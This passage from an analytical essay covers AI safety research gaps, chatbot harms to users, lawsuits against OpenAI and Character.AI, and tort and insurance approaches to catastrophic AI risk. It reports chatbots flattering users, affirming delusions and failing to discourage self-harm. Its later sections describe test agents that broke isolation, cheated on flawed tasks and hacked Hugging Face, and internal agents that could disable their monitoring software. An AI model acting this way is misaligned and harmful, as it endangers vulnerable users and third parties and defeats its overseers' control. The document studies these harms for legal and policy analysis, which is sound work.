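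Research on emotional harm shows the same gap. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) criticizes standard tests for not checking whether a chatbot recognizes a crisis or encourages dependence, and says that experimental work on these questions is only now catching up with real incidents. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) reviews earlier research and also finds that existing safety mechanisms don't fully address the psychological risks of using chatbots, which can build up over many conversations.

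*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, attributes this neglect to a narrow idea of where safety comes from. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model tells cases apart.) It argues that researchers mostly try to improve the model, or carry out audits and paperwork without checking whether these make anyone safer. It recommends that researchers instead study the organizations that build AI, and that companies reward "curmudgeons" who keep looking for problems. An engineer who had objected to Uber's one-second braking delay might have been one.

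In 2021, DeepMind researchers published a widely cited list of dangers from language models that already included harms from human-computer interaction. The risk was known, but someone still had to do the experiments. AI safety lacked people from professions such as pharmacy and psychiatry because it recruited largely through online forums and campus groups that they had little reason to visit.

The counts may understate how much these professions did. Silva and Oduro looked only at computing conferences, but psychiatrists normally publish in medical journals. Strauss and colleagues included journals and found more medical papers than the companies' output would suggest, though only about a quarter of the medical papers in their sample counted as safety research. Some relevant work therefore existed under other names. Even so, the shortage of researchers trained to study people probably explains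 the lack of attention better than company secrecy does, because universities had the same shortage.

### Left to AI ethics

Safety researchers could reasonably have assumed that harms to ordinary people were being handled by AI ethics, a neighboring field that has long studied the effects of AI on society. In Silva and Oduro's count, 77.8% of ethics papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, about seven times the share of safety papers.

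AI safety and AI ethics researchers don't work together much. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. Still, about half of authors with at least two papers had used key terms from both.

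AI safety and AI ethics researchers also seldom discuss each other's ideas. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score 3,555 safety and ethics papers and checked some of the scores themselves. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning the papers neither discussed the other field's positions in depth nor combined its concerns with their own. Only 32 papers attacked the other field outright, so the public quarrels between the two camps are a poor guide to their research.

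This can divide a single problem between two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list emotional over-reliance on AI among the risks for AI ethics, and sycophancy among those for AI safety. A lonely man who talks to a flattering chatbot every night may suffer from both. A safety researcher would measure how often the chatbot flatters him, and an ethics researcher might ask why he has come to depend on it. Someone has to study both to find out whether the flattery causes the dependence.

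However, AI ethics never really took up the subject of injured users. About 42% of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's count concerned fairness and discrimination, and another 23% concerned privacy and surveillance. Their 20 topics do not include physical injury from a wrong answer or psychological harm from using a chatbot. A different classification might turn up some papers on these harms, but the emphasis makes sense because much of AI ethics grew out of evidence that AI treats some groups worse than others. One health algorithm, for example, referred too few Black patients for extra care.

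A chatbot that gives everyone the same ten-day schedule treats them equally. Researchers looking for discrimination would notice the schedule only if some groups got it more often, such as people who wrote in a particular dialect. Safety researchers could assume that ethics researchers dealt with present harms, but most ethics researchers were studying different ones, so neither field covered harms like the woman's seizure.

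### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics often go further and accuse people who warn about extinction of drawing attention away from the harms AI is already causing. The best-known version is probably a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, which told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Its premise is that talent, money and attention are limited, so whatever goes to speculative dangers can't go to real ones.

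Attention is limited, but that doesn't show that attention to extinction reduces attention to harms to users. It could take attention from something unrelated to AI, or make people take every danger from AI more seriously. The accusation could also be about the public's worries, donors' money or researchers' choice of topics, and each would need different evidence.

The best evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines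 were real ones, rewritten with ChatGPT in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone similar across groups. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter, depending on the experiment.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't make people less convinced that AI could cause immediate harms. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In the third, the rise was smaller and no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested.

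One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right, although their paper's title makes a slightly stronger claim.

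The experiments can't show much about funding or research agendas. Participants read a few headlines once, while a foundation's staff may hear about extinction from colleagues for years. Participants also rated the dangers separately, so they could call all of them serious, but a foundation that spends more of its $10 million on one danger has less for the others. The immediate harms that worried people most were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, not injuries to people using a chatbot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly takes the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

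The known funding figures give the accusation little support. In November 2023, about five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's current harms, without setting a deadline. That is close to what Coefficient Giving has given since January 2024 to groups preparing for very powerful AI. The Ford Foundation also increased its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. Nobody knows what these donors would have given if the public had never heard of AI extinction, but funding for work on current harms clearly continued. Little of it may have gone to injured users, since "current harms" covers everything from biased hiring software to surveillance.

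Research papers show a similar pattern. Between 2020 and 2025, safety's share of the papers in Silva and Oduro's count rose about thirteenfold, while the share for ethics stayed between 5 and 7%. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 a year to 1,213. At the machine learning and language conferences, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2%, so safety papers may have crowded out some ethics papers there.

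If safety research crowded out other work, papers about catastrophe probably account for little of it. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming, biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, or controlling AI systems that might resist. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72%. Still, fear of extinction surely motivated some of the people who wrote those papers, and much of the research on catastrophe appears outside these conferences. Strauss and colleagues blame both concern about existential risk and commercial incentives for the shortage of research on products in use, but they counted topics, not motives, so their data can't show how much each contributed.

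The accusation is most convincing against institutions that write down their priorities. Britain's institute had dropped bias from its remit by the time it became the AI Security Institute. Silva and Oduro describe the leading AI companies' safety policies, which set out what a model must be able to do before the company has to add protections. These policies concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. One exception is the policy of Cohere, which sells language models. That policy also covers "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use". An evaluator working from one of the other policies has no instruction to check withdrawal schedules, even if the public is worried about them.

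## What product-safety reasoning finds in chatbot harms

A single wrong answer hurt the woman with the sedative. Other users have been harmed over months of conversation in which a chatbot agreed with a delusion or responded badly to talk of suicide. A products lawyer would ask much the same questions about these cases as about Erling Larsen's. Could the company foresee that people in this state would use its product? Does the design make things worse for them, and could the company have changed it at a reasonable cost?

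### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seem unusually attached to the chatbot.

Using ChatGPT's user count at the time, more than 800 million a week, the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two shares into 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* adds all three to get nearly three million. But OpenAI says the groups overlap, since someone can be both suicidal and attached to ChatGPT, so the total could be from 1.2 million to about 3 million. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related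 work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million in February 2026 but gave no new percentages. If the shares hadn't changed, the suicide figure would have been about 1.35 million.

These estimates depend on software that flags conversations, and a small error rate matters a lot for something this rare. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are in crisis, and the software flags 900 of them plus one in a thousand of everybody else. It would flag about 1,900 people, and more than half of them wouldn't be in crisis.

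Even a perfect count of the users who mention suicide couldn't show that ChatGPT harms anyone, because some of them would have been in crisis without it. The World Health Organization counts more than 720,000 suicides a year, or about 9 per 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, about 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered the risk by 5%, there would be about 3,500 more or fewer deaths a year, and the share of users who mention suicide wouldn't show which.

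The estimates are much better evidence that OpenAI can foresee the problem. The judges in *Larsen* relied on an estimate of how many cars end up in serious accidents, and OpenAI's own figures indicate that its ordinary users include people in crisis. For deaths before October 2025, though, a plaintiff would have to show what the company knew earlier.

### Why chatbots flatter people

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train chatbots on people's approval. People compare two answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, the reward model will give such answers higher scores.

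Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a modest bias can grow. In their idealized model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer optimizes for it. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer gets one score and every correction gets another, so

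new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × gap),

where the gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that aircraft are following him. Before this training, the chatbot would agree 20% of the time, or odds of 1 to 4. If raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time, a standard reward model learns a reward gap of 1. After training with β at 1, the chatbot agrees 40% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 65% of the time, even though the raters' preferences are the same. If the gap were negative, the same training would make the chatbot correct him more often.

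Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models gave higher scores to agreeing with the user than to correcting the error on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

People seem to like being agreed with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less agreeable one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. The conflicts were fairly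 minor, and the experiment measured people's intentions rather than their actions.

Two recent papers suggest that approval is only part of the explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. The models first learned to follow instructions from example answers their developers had chosen, and were then trained on preferences. After the first of these stages, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training, which increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

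In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of people's preferences between answers. The preferred answers were only slightly more agreeable than the alternatives, and often in cases where the user was right. The researchers found a larger effect when they gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the user's message, which raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. They are from Meta, which makes chatbots.

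Results from small open models may not hold for ChatGPT, whose developer can also train on ratings from an enormous number of users. Still, they weaken a defense that a company might use, that its chatbot flatters people because people asked for flattery. The company makes design decisions when it chooses the example answers and whether the chatbot remembers the user, just as a carmaker does when it chooses where to put a steering shaft.

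### Why long conversations are riskier

A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, or as much of it as fits in its context window. After 300 messages in which it has played a conscious being in love with the user, another reply in that role is a natural continuation. A rule it learned mostly from short exchanges may then have less influence.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the conversation would continue for more than twice as long. The romance may not have kept people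 talking, since people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to turn romantic.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by giving them parts of these real conversations and having them write the next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when they were given 350 additional earlier messages. One model's written reasoning justified a claim to be alive as part of a story. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations about self-harm and suicide, but it used its own test and definition of a good answer.

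Both papers draw on chats from the same small group of users. Nearly all the chats came from people already in trouble, so neither paper shows how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong. But a safety regulator wouldn't necessarily need to know that. NHTSA's standard for a defect requires only a non-trivial number of failures. By that standard, a chatbot that fails to discourage self-harm in 41% of tests has a serious problem, even if the tests are deliberately hard.

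### What happens to users

Randomized trials are the best way to find out whether chatbots cause harm. The strongest so far is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user, much as a drug trial varies the dose. 2,028 British adults talked to one version or another every weekday for four weeks, and a separate group of 1,506 had one conversation.

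In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. People who had the warmer versions were also about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. Developers who train chatbots on ratings from a first conversation would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later.

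In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked at OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. People who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, not the amount of use, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to use it more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, links sustained use to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being, but has a similar limitation.

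Other trials found no harm, or even some benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who used a companion chatbot for 21 days were no lonelier than people who played word games. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that loneliness fell faster over a semester among people given an AI tool for mental health than in a control group. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* also describes a randomized trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. People on a waiting list get no treatment while they wait, so the trial can't show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist, but the comparison is fair for the many people with depression who don't have one.

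None of these trials rules out rare, severe harm. If four weeks with a chatbot caused a delusional episode in one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would most likely have no cases, but 800 million users would have 80,000. Researchers also watch their participants and try to keep them safe, a protection ordinary users don't have. Drug regulators have the same problem and rely partly on doctors' reports after a drug goes on sale. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is a review of psychiatrists' notes, cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. The review can't show how many of them would have become ill anyway.

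Chatbots probably help some lonely or depressed people a little, have little effect on most, and may seriously harm a small number. This matters for the risk-utility test because a safeguard that protects the people at risk of serious harm can also reduce the benefit to those the chatbots help.

### Safer designs and what they cost

Companies have made or proposed several changes, and the evidence for most of them is thin.

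| Change | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Clinicians working with OpenAI found 39 to 52% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o | Some users miss the warmer model |
| Age checks | Chatbots told to expect a teenager failed fewer safety checks in *SAFE-Teen*'s simulations | Adults mistaken for minors may have to show a selfie or ID |
| Parental controls | OpenAI reports "encouraging engagement" but no effect on harm | Teenagers lose privacy and may stop confiding |
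| Reminders to take a break | Little published evidence that they prevent harm | A minor nuisance |
| Ending the conversation | Little published evidence for users in crisis | May leave a suicidal person alone |
| No open-ended chat for minors | Removes the hazard from that app, if the age check works | Teenagers lose any benefit and may go to another app |

Retraining has the best support. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 wrote delusional content in 15.6% of its replies, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o on the same conversations, and it discouraged harm far more often than most models. Newer models weren't always better, however, and even the best ones sometimes failed. (OpenAI has since released GPT-6.)

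A plaintiff suing over GPT-4o has to show that a safer design was possible when OpenAI was selling that model, and GPT-5.4 came out too late to be evidence of this. The older GPT-4 Turbo is better evidence, since its rate of delusional content was 32.3%. But it discouraged harm in only 13.2% of the relevant replies, about half the rate in the original transcripts, which came mostly from GPT-4o. The Third Restatement requires the alternative to be safer overall, and OpenAI could argue that GPT-4 Turbo wasn't.

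The findings on long conversations suggest that reminders to take a break may target the wrong problem. If someone goes for a walk and then returns to the same conversation, all 300 messages are still part of the chatbot's input. Starting a new conversation would probably help more, unless the chatbot's memory feature brings back the old one. A company could test both approaches quite cheaply.

Ending a conversation is harder to judge. In August 2025, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end abusive conversations, mainly out of concern for the models' own possible welfare. It told them not to do so when users might be about to hurt themselves or others. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son died by suicide, fault OpenAI because, they allege, its 2024 guidelines told the model not to quit when a user talked about self-harm. Talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients, according to *Characterizing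 Delusional Spirals*, but indulging fantasies about suicide may make things worse. A chatbot that kept talking but would discuss only how to get help might be better than one that quit or one that kept talking without that limit, though researchers would have to test that too.

Character.AI made the most drastic change, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. That may be right for an app built around artificial characters, but most use of AI for companionship happens on other products. Of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' survey who had used AI for company or emotional support, 68% had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

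### What lawsuits added

Lawsuits normally name the plaintiff and describe what happened in detail, whereas research papers describe anonymous participants. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026. One is over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, according to the group, had no history of mental illness. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man who already had bipolar disorder. If both accounts are accurate, a company can't protect everyone by screening only for users with a diagnosis. But these are allegations, and lawyers choose cases they think they can win, so the suits can't show who is most at risk.

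Lawsuits can also expose a company's records. The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages in their son's chats for self-harm content, and that the conversations continued anyway. If so, the case resembles the Williston crash, where Tesla's software also had enough information to prevent the misuse. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT urged the boy to seek help more than 100 times and that he misused it by getting around its safeguards. The misuse defense looks weak because OpenAI could surely foresee that a suicidal teenager would try this, but a jury may still doubt that the chatbot caused his death.

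Some of this evidence has stayed out of public view. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had read her son's last messages but that she hadn't been allowed to, because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets. Her case then settled on undisclosed terms. The settlement may have compensated her family, but it also meant that no trial would make the company's documents public.

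### What California's SB 243 added

SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Operators must have and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal users that includes referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps against sexually explicit content. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

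The law requires some safeguards without proof that they work. That is reasonable for crisis referrals, which cost little, but the three-hour reminder seems more like a guess. The phrase "knows that a user is a minor" is a bigger weakness, because a company that never checks ages can say it didn't know. A reasonable-care rule like the CPSC's would close that gap.

SB 243 may be most useful to researchers. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Researchers could then follow each company's figures over time, which they can't do now. But the figures won't count injuries, and a company with a sensitive detector will look worse than one that ignores its users' distress.

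### Did the lawsuits change the products?

The dates make it tempting to say so.

| Date | Lawsuits and government action | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | Character.AI announces crisis pop-ups and new protections for minors the same week |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI on August 26 | OpenAI announces break reminders on August 4 and plans for parental controls on August 26 |
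| September 2025 | The FTC demands information from seven chatbot companies; Garcia and Matthew Raine testify in the Senate | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243 | OpenAI reports its retrained model; Character.AI announces its limit for minors |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI's limit takes effect |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Character.AI settles | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages in ChatGPT |

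The suits probably had some effect. OpenAI announced parental controls on the day the Raines sued it, so the lawsuit probably influenced at least the timing of that announcement. But OpenAI had announced break reminders three weeks earlier, and it had withdrawn its sycophantic update to GPT-4o before that. New features also take time to build, so work on some of the others probably began before anyone sued.

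The suits, the laws and the product changes also have common causes, since the deaths and the newspaper stories about them would have alarmed lawyers, legislators and company staff at the same time. By October 2025, Character.AI was facing several lawsuits, an FTC inquiry and a new state law, so the dates don't show which of these led it to restrict minors. Companies can also change a product for fear of a lawsuit before anyone sues. If they did, the table understates the effect of liability.

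Comparing companies that were sued with companies that weren't would help show whether the lawsuits prompted the safeguards. Anthropic, which is not a defendant in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, also added mental health safeguards to Claude in 2025. Companies might have done this without the lawsuits, or Anthropic might have wanted to avoid being sued like its competitors. Internal messages about why each company made its changes would be much better evidence, and the California cases may produce some if they don't settle first.

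## Where product-safety reasoning runs out

The woman with the sedative would make a fairly conventional plaintiff. Other people probably got similar schedules, so the company can learn from her case. She survived, she was using the company's own product, and the company can afford to pay her. If the company changes nothing, the number of seizures this year is also a rough guide to the number next year. Product-safety reasoning relies on all of these conditions, and advanced AI can break each of them.

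### Failures that repeat

NHTSA can investigate bad brakes because they fail in more than one car. Human extinction can't happen twice, but many less extreme failures do repeat. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Engineers can study such incidents much as they study brake failures. Loss of control used to be the standard example of a danger with no past cases to learn from, but small-scale cases now exist.

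The assumption that a past rate predicts the next year's is harder to defend. Road deaths change slowly because cars, roads and drivers change slowly. AI companies replace their models every few months, and the complaint describes the models OpenAI is developing as "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. The number of times an old model escaped is therefore weak evidence of how often a more capable one will escape, or what it will do afterwards.

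Suppose a company tests 10,000 agents and none escapes. If agents fail independently, as toasters do, the same arithmetic as for the withdrawal schedules gives 95% confidence that the escape rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The company might then expect at most 15 escapes if it runs 50,000 agents. But AI agents can share what they learn, as hundreds did in July 2026, so one that escapes could teach others how.

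### A break-in by agents nobody had bought

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

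The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face got in touch.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to analyze the records. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say they disclose any redaction that was important to their conclusions. The counts are therefore approximate, and the motive is an inference from what the agents wrote.

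The damage seems to have been modest. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents accessed five customer datasets. This was third-party harm, since Hugging Face and its customers didn't have to use an OpenAI product to be harmed.

Products liability offers them little. The Third Restatement applies it to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, but OpenAI was running these agents on its own computers. A court also couldn't judge them by what an ordinary consumer would expect, because the agents had no consumers. The new European directive compensates people but not companies, so it wouldn't help Hugging Face either.

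The Uber test car in Tempe raised a similar problem, since nobody could buy it and its victim had no dealings with Uber. Negligence law covers both cases because it requires people to take reasonable care toward strangers, whether or not they have sold anything. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that under another old rule, people who blast dynamite or keep a pet tiger have to pay for the injuries they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. American law calls such activities abnormally dangerous, and Weil would treat developing the most advanced AI in much the same way. A court might hesitate, because the rule is for activities that remain very dangerous even when people are careful. In its complaint, California blames a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", which suggests that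 a better one would have contained the agents. If so, negligence fits the case well enough. But nobody knows yet whether even a careful company can reliably contain agents like these.

Models that a company uses only internally have no customers to complain about them and no outside researchers to test them. They may also be more dangerous than those on sale. A carmaker tests a prototype on a closed track because the prototype might be unsafe. California alleges that OpenAI adds safeguards to the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them in its experiments. OpenAI has a reasonable motive for this, since testers need to know what a model can do without safeguards, but it makes containing the model much more important. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that, according to the state, OpenAI also discovered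 in the fall that agents it was using internally could disable the software monitoring them.

### When the damage exceeds what the company owns

When a victim dies, the family can still sue, as the Raines did. But a lawsuit needs a defendant that can pay, and after a disaster a company would run out of money long before it had compensated all the victims.

A company that cares only about money will weigh a precaution's burden, B, against P × L, as in the Hand formula, but it can't lose more than its assets, A. It will take the precaution only if

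B < P × (L or A, whichever is smaller).

Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would remove this risk. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so the precaution is worth five times what it costs. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year, and it will skip the precaution.

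A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little financial reason to prevent it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Replacing negligence with strict liability doesn't solve it, because the company would lose everything under either rule. Many executives care about more than money and would pay for precautions anyway, but not because of the law.

### Damages for near misses

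Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. It therefore proposes that courts make companies pay before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system did a small amount of harm in a way that could have turned out much worse, the company would pay for that harm, plus punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

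In the example, ordinary liability makes the company bear only $50 million of the $1 billion in expected damage each year, leaving out $950 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a minor accident that costs $10 million. If the court added $9.5 billion in punitive damages to each minor accident, the company would pay an extra $950 million a year on average. The $200 million precaution would then be well worth its cost to the company.

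This works only if there are enough minor accidents. If the chance of a minor accident were 1 in 100, the punitive damages would have to be $95 billion, which the company doesn't have. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that his approach can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. Some alignment researchers fear a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it, and such a system might never produce a near miss.

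A court would also have to estimate the larger risk, and a jury would have very little basis for choosing between experts who disagreed about it. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a good candidate for Weil's proposal, because the harm was small and the conduct was alarming. Suppose one expert testifies that OpenAI took a one in a million chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, and another testifies that the chance was one in a thousand. The expected loss is $1 million under the first estimate and $1 billion under the second.

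American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the victim's own damages would be constitutional. An award of $9.5 billion on top of $10 million in damages would be 950 times as large. Congress could turn the charge into a civil penalty, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

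The most practical objection is that companies would have a strong reason to hide near misses, or to prevent the minor accidents while leaving the larger danger in place. Weil answers the second problem by arguing that damages should depend heavily on how closely the minor harm is linked to the larger risk. That is sensible, but the court would have to know even more about a danger that specialists don't understand well. As for hiding near misses, OpenAI apparently didn't notice a break-in by 700 of its own agents, and the prospect of paying billions of dollars wouldn't encourage a company to look harder. A near-miss rule would have to come with something like the CPSC's reasonable-care rule.

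### Insurance and the example of nuclear power

Weil would also make AI companies buy insurance. His framework would require more coverage as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities increase, according to an advertisement for his talk (Harvard College, 2026).

If the company in the example had to insure itself for $500 billion, a fair premium would be about $500 million a year. An insurer that knew the $200 million precaution removed the risk would charge far less to a company that took it, so taking the precaution would save the company money. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company before anything went wrong, which a court can't do.

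However, insurers set prices largely from past claims, and they have none for AI catastrophes. They would probably charge extra for the uncertainty or refuse to sell a policy. Coverage of $500 billion would also tie up a large part of the capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Compulsory insurance could make companies answerable for much larger accidents than they are now, but private insurers couldn't cover a trillion-dollar one.

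The nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers wouldn't sell enough coverage for a reactor accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under the current version, the operator of a large power plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which makes roughly $16 billion available. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do.

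A similar pool for AI would make Anthropic and Google help pay for OpenAI's accidents, which would give each company a reason to care about the others' precautions and to report reckless behavior. But there are only a handful of leading AI companies, compared with dozens of nuclear operators, so each share would have to be enormous.

The cap is harder to defend. It protects operators from the largest losses, so it writes the judgment-proof problem into law. Removing the cap doesn't necessarily help. Japan set no limit on what Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, owed after the 2011 disaster. Tepco owed far more than it could pay, and the government had to take over the company in 2012.

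Nuclear power is also a poor precedent for making liability the main safeguard. Both countries required a license before a reactor could operate, and neither relied on the threat of damages to keep reactors safe.

### Consumer law and rogue agents

American officials are nevertheless using consumer law against both kinds of danger. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI about the break-in. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) calls the model "experimental" but objects that OpenAI can't or won't ensure the safety of its "products".

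On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the suits are separate but share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public its products were safe and trustworthy when they were harmful. Most of their examples are harms to users, such as dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and failures to discourage suicide. But the states also cite agents that hacked other companies, and Iowa has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Idaho's complaint, as quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), lists "lost loved ones, disturbing cyberattacks, and now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

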